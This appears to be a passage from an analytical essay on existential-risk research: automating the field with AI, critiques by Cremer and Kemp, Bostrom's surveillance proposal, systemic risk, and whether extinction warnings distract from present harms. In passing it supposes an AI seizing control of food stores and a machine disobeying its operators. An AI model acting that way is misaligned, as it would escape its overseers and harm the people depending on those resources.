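People can also prepare to use AI well by collecting the data it will need and writing down precise questions for it. Governments can change the purchasing and secrecy rules that stop civil servants from using the best models. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that rapid change has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that officials do not dismiss each small step as unimportant. This is mostly work for people who know AI and government, and an organisation like GovAI could do much of it.

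The argument assumes that AI progress will be as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. If progress is much slower, automation will not threaten the field for a long time, and many of these preparations will be less urgent. They would rarely be wasted, though, since a country benefits from sensible rules on autonomous weapons however fast AI advances.

Research on existential risk is also unusually hard to hand over to AI, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that people might trust a system on questions they can't check if it has a strong record on questions they can. The tournament gives a reason to doubt this, since participants' accuracy on short-range forecasts had almost no relation to how much risk they saw by 2100. Two AI systems could likewise have equally good records but give estimates of extinction risk that differ tenfold, and people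 would have to examine the reasoning behind each estimate to choose between them.

A conflict of interest makes this worse. The companies that sell the most capable AI would also supply the AI used to assess whether it is too dangerous to sell. Independent researchers could compare results from several companies' models, but they would need to know enough to notice a bad argument. Automation might therefore reduce the number of people needed for each study while making the people who remain more important.

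### What would be left for a general field

Someone still has to compare dangers before deciding how to divide money among them. A biologist can say how to reduce the risk from viruses, and an engineer how to reduce the risk from AI, but each tends to think her own subject is the most urgent. Comparing the two requires common definitions and methods, and someone with no stake in the answer.

The field's record at comparing risks is mixed. It has produced shared definitions, and its researchers have thought hard about how to estimate the chance of events that have never happened. Yet a quarter of its publications are on AI, and hardly any are on ecosystem collapse. That pattern would be strange if the field aimed to compare risks even-handedly, but it makes more sense if researchers mainly chose dangers that nobody else was studying, which is also useful.

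General comparisons of risks can also come from outside a permanent field. Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, discuss climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids. The Global Challenges Foundation brought them together for the report, and Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) notes that three of them belong to Future Earth's network of environmental researchers. All the contributors called for better global governance. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which once dealt mainly with nuclear war, now also covers climate change, biosecurity and AI, and its *2025 Annual Report* reports more than 500,000 readers a month. Both publications reach people that an academic journal would not. But a report with one expert for each danger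 can easily list the dangers without saying which deserves more money, since no contributor wants to put a colleague's subject last.

Looking for unknown dangers is the hardest task to hand over to specialists, because a specialist has to know which danger to study. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next hundred years would have missed many of the largest problems. This is a reason to keep looking, but also to expect little from the search. If the next danger can't be foreseen, preparations that help in almost any disaster, such as stored food, reliable communications and governments that can make decisions quickly, will do more good than a longer list of threats.

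Still, the search has succeeded at least once. According to Jehn and colleagues, Bostrom's 2002 paper mentioned AI only in passing. Over the next two decades, a small group of generalists worked out why AI might be dangerous, when most computer scientists had no reason to. By the time capable systems arrived, there were people ready to work for governments and companies. The generalists could have been wrong about AI, as Bostrom seems to have been about how soon nanotechnology would matter. Such a search will produce false alarms, but it can be worth funding even if most of the possible risks it identifies turn out not to be serious.

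This history suggests that the general field is most useful early on, when it takes up a neglected danger, develops the first ideas and trains the first people. A new speciality with more money then takes over both the ideas and the people. If technology speeds up, new dangers should appear more often, giving the general field more to do. But specialists may also arrive sooner, as they did with AI after 2022, so the field would spend less time on each subject. It could become more useful and still stay small, provided that somebody keeps funding it between successes.

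## Would more influence for the field do good?

More influence for the field would do good if its advice helped governments and donors make catastrophe less likely. Some critics who take the danger seriously, including several who work in the field, doubt that it would. They think the field represents too few people, recommends remedies that could be disastrous, focuses on the wrong sources of danger, and draws attention away from people whom technology is already harming.

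### A small group with unusual values

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the field's original and most influential outlook. It combines transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, and a strong form of longtermism, in which effects on the far future can outweigh all of an action's effects on people alive today. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

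Few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks.

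Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be right. They worry that the field's values can settle questions that look scientific. For example, Bostrom's definition counts a permanent halt to technology as a catastrophe, so even a ban on dangerous research can look like a danger.

They also think the field's methods are weak. Its definitions leave open how much of humanity's potential must be lost before a catastrophe counts as existential, so two careful researchers could classify the same event differently. Expected-value calculations can also make almost any project look essential. Bostrom considered a 1% chance that $10^{54}$ people would one day exist. On that assumption, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by $10^{-40}$ would save a trillion lives on average, over a hundred times the number of people alive now. Nobody could tell whether a real project had lowered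 the risk by that much or raised it.

These objections are strongest against arguments that depend on the far future. Jones's calculations, and Shulman and Thornley's case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, rely mostly on what living people would pay to stay alive, so people can accept them without being transhumanists. Cremer and Kemp themselves treat extinction as something nearly everyone wants to avoid. Their criticism is therefore a reason to be careful about which futures the field tries to protect, but it doesn't justify ignoring the field's work on extinction.

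Other critics think the group made up its mind about AI too early. *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, a September 2026 New York Times article by Broad and Metz, quotes Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, who saw the effective altruism movement develop at Oxford. He says too many of its thinkers interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. But a belief formed early can still be right. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did. That supports the experts' view of how capable AI would become, though not their view of what it would do to people.

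As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp want to make the field more democratic by bringing in people with a wider range of backgrounds and beliefs, and by having assemblies of ordinary citizens consider its recommendations before governments act on them. They cite theoretical work in which diverse groups of problem-solvers outperform less diverse groups whose members are individually more accurate. The tournament's results give mixed support to this idea. Pooling many people's forecasts improved accuracy, but educated members of the public were much less accurate than experts or superforecasters. Citizens may therefore be better placed to decide which risks are worth taking than to estimate the size of those risks. An assembly would also leave out future generations, and it might be too slow for decisions about fast-moving technology.

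### When the remedy is the danger

Response risk is the chance that a remedy will itself cause harm. Cremer and Kemp worry especially about what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to take emergency powers and then keep them. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The American president alone was given the power to order a nuclear attack because of the threat of sudden nuclear war. People will accept more drastic responses to threats they fear more, and human extinction is about as frightening as a threat can be.

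Their main example is a passage in Bostrom (2019), the essay that compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software checks the recordings for signs that somebody is preparing an act of mass destruction. If there are any, an officer in a monitoring station looks at the pictures and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

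Bostrom writes that his argument is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but that other reasons might outweigh it, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He notes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to hold unusual opinions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and background checks for people who work in certain laboratories. He later told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

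However, Bostrom went beyond a thought experiment. He argued that states might have to build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, because building one might take years while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admitted that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it fully on, but said the risk might be worth accepting. Cremer and Kemp point out that his essay appeared in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, and that he promoted the idea in a popular talk and a magazine article. They are wrong to call surveillance his "preferred solution", but right that an official who wanted such powers could easily quote him.

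The field counts permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so the proposal can be judged by comparing the existential risk it removes with the risk it adds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an easily made weapon will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and that universal surveillance would halve it, removing 2.5 percentage points of risk. If surveillance also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by three points, it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows how large either effect would be, which is a strong argument for starting with reversible measures.

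Bostrom's best defence is that frightened governments may build something much worse than a system designed calmly with safeguards. The Patriot Act, for example, followed a real attack. The safeguards could include software that requires several independent bodies to agree before anyone sees a recording. Building the system carefully in advance might therefore lower the risk of tyranny by making a panicked project unnecessary. But this assumes that later governments would keep the safeguards, and Cremer and Kemp's examples suggest that governments remove them in emergencies.

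Cremer and Kemp would rather see governments stop some dangerous technologies, an option they think the field dismisses too quickly. Their example is weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. Countries agreed a treaty against such uses in 1976, and research seems to have declined. This shows that a ban can work, but the weapon was of doubtful value, so states gave up little. A ban on something that makes its owner rich or powerful would be harder to keep. The complaint that people worried about AI rarely ask how to slow it down has become less accurate since 2021, because several of them proposed ways to do so in 2026.

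### A list of hazards or a fragile world

Another group of critics thinks the field focuses too much on what might strike humanity, at the expense of studying the condition of the world it would strike. Researchers typically list dangers such as AI, engineered viruses, nuclear war and asteroids, then ask whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp think they should instead ask how much each danger raises the overall chance of extinction, including by making other dangers worse.

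A method borrowed from climate research divides risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In the case of a large volcanic eruption, the hazard is the eruption itself, which dims the sun and ruins harvests. Exposure is the number of people it affects, including those far away who eat imported grain. Vulnerability is how badly they suffer, which depends partly on how much food they have stored. Response is what governments do next. For example, countries that ban food exports to protect their own people usually push prices up further for everyone else.

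Suppose an eruption threatens the food supply of a billion people and 2% of them, or 20 million, die. If panicked export bans double the death rate, 40 million die. A treaty that prevented those bans would save 20 million lives without making the eruption any less likely. A researcher who studied only volcanoes might never think of such a treaty, which would also help after a nuclear war or a crop disease.

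Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, argue that the world has become more vulnerable as it has become more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. For example, the number of air passengers rose from two billion to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which helps diseases spread. Much of the world's food comes from a few kinds of grain and a few exporting countries. These changes also bring wealth and protect people from small shocks, since a country with a poor harvest can buy food from another.

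They explain the trade-off by imagining 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. If each separate ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a year, about one falls every year and the chance of losing all of them is practically zero. If tying them together cuts the yearly chance of a fall to one in 1,000, far fewer fall on average, but any fall takes down all 100. Tying them together is therefore more dangerous for someone who needs at least one ladder left standing.

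History gives this view some support. Kemp told a conference in Vienna marking von Foerster's doomsday that societies rarely collapse for a single reason, according to the Hindustan Times report. The Western Roman Empire fell in 476 after centuries of political turmoil, economic trouble and military defeat. In August 2026 Kemp and his colleagues published a comparison of how well placed countries are to avoid a global disaster. Australia came out best because it is large and isolated and has plenty of farmland, but a country that survives one kind of disaster may be vulnerable to another.

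But Rome's fall, unlike extinction, left many survivors. Arnscheidt and colleagues reply that a collapse today could be harder to recover from, because people have already used up most of the easily reached fossil fuels. A small, scattered population could then die out. They admit this is speculative. It is also unclear how much a sturdier society would help against some dangers. Full grain stores would keep people alive through years of failed harvests, but they wouldn't stop a virus that infected everyone or an AI system that had taken control of the stores.

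The systemic view can also be hard to use. Arnscheidt and colleagues say nobody can fully understand a system as complex as the world economy, and that any institution created to manage it becomes part of that complexity and could make things worse. A list of hazards is crude, but it gives a funder somewhere to start. The best way to divide effort probably depends on the danger. Nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption, so all the useful work is on exposure, vulnerability and response. If the danger would come from a technology that does not exist yet, people may still be able to remove the hazard.

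### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI is already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, quotes its claim that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The present harms that concern such critics include biased decisions, fake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a criticism on behalf of poorer countries, that wealthy people who treat extinction as the most important risk can overlook people who are suffering now, such as those affected by misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

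In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper style, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely different outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

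Headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, concern about AI's ability to cause immediate harm rose slightly.

One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for many comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, the rating instead rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. Hoes said, with suitable caution, in a University of Zurich news report that discussion of long-term risks does not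 "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments are good evidence that people can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about discrimination, but they provide little evidence about money or law. A foundation that gives another million dollars to research on extinction has a million less for everything else, and a parliament has time to pass only a limited number of laws. The experiments also left out competition for space in the news. They compared people who read about extinction with people who had read nothing, but a newspaper may print a story about extinction instead of one about a biased hiring program.

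The clearest sign of competition for money comes from within the field, where researchers on other catastrophes say that work on AI has taken much of their funding. That doesn't show that extinction research took money from work on discrimination or misinformation, since its donors might never have funded that work. Researchers could test this by comparing foundations' grants and lawmakers' bills before and after a burst of news about extinction. The two causes also overlap. For example, a law that required companies to let outsiders test their models could help catch both racial bias and instructions for making weapons.

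### Warnings that misfire

A warning can also make the danger worse by advertising it. Speakers in Vienna worried that this was happening with AI. If companies keep saying that their models could outwit people and cripple a country's power supply, governments may conclude that they need such models before their rivals get them. Investors may decide that anything so powerful must be valuable and fund its development.

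Keeping quiet can also do harm, because governments can see for themselves what AI does well but can't prepare for a danger that nobody tells them about. The conference report suggests that warnings help most when they describe believable consequences and a way to avoid them. For example, telling a general that a machine could defeat any army mainly gives the general a reason to buy one, whereas a warning that it may disobey its operators, along with tests that would show whether it does, is a reason to wait for the tests.

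Failed predictions can damage the field's credibility, but they shouldn't always. Suppose people think a warning is equally likely to be sound, with a 10% chance of disaster within ten years, or baseless, with no chance at all. If ten years pass without a disaster, they should still think there is a 47% chance that the warning was sound. If the warning had given a 90% chance of disaster, they should think there is only a 9% chance that it was sound. Researchers who give honest probabilities therefore have less to lose than those who say that disaster is certain, provided that the public remembers the probability as well as the predicted disaster.

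The comparison gets harder when people act on the warning. An averted disaster looks like a false alarm, because in both cases nothing happens. The Vienna report gives the example of COVID-19 models, which led governments to impose lockdowns that helped stop the models' worst predictions from coming true. This is a fair defense of a forecast that didn't come true, but forecasters can also use it to excuse any mistake. It is convincing only if there is separate evidence that the danger was real and that people's actions reduced it. Von Foerster's forecast fails that test, but the warnings about the ozone layer pass it, because evidence of the damage was mounting when governments acted.

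A field that reports good news as well as bad is also easier to believe. Broad and Metz describe a recent blog post in which Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction. Officials can use a mixed report like this to decide where to spend less, though it won't raise as much money as an announcement that everything is getting worse.

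### Which reforms has the field adopted?

Cremer and Kemp proposed that researchers study the chance of extinction separately from the question of what kind of future is best, state their moral and factual assumptions openly, learn from climate science and disaster research, and let a much wider range of people judge their recommendations. The first reform would prevent a mistake that journalists have made repeatedly, which is to report Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. His figure also includes outcomes that people would survive. In June 2022, *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* raised similar concerns about diversity and accountability but did not offer definitive answers.

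The field has made visible progress in learning from disaster research. The Cambridge centre now works on systemic risk, including a report by Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, in *global systemic risk*, on how separate dangers interact. Two of the centre's researchers, Sundaram and Mani, thank staff at the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council for help with their 2025 review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. But these are signs of new interests and contacts at one institution. Lawrence and colleagues write that researchers still usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately.

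The field shows less sign of change in who takes part. In Jehn and colleagues' count, most of the field's authors were men, and most of its publications came from the United States and Britain. The count covers many years, so it could hide recent improvement. But Cremer and Kemp thought the most important reform was to give ordinary citizens a say in what the field recommends, and none of the changes at Cambridge does this. The field's leaders and donors would also lose the most from this reform, because a citizens' assembly with real power could reject their advice. A donor could test the idea cheaply by letting randomly chosen citizens question the experts and then divide a small part of the grant budget.
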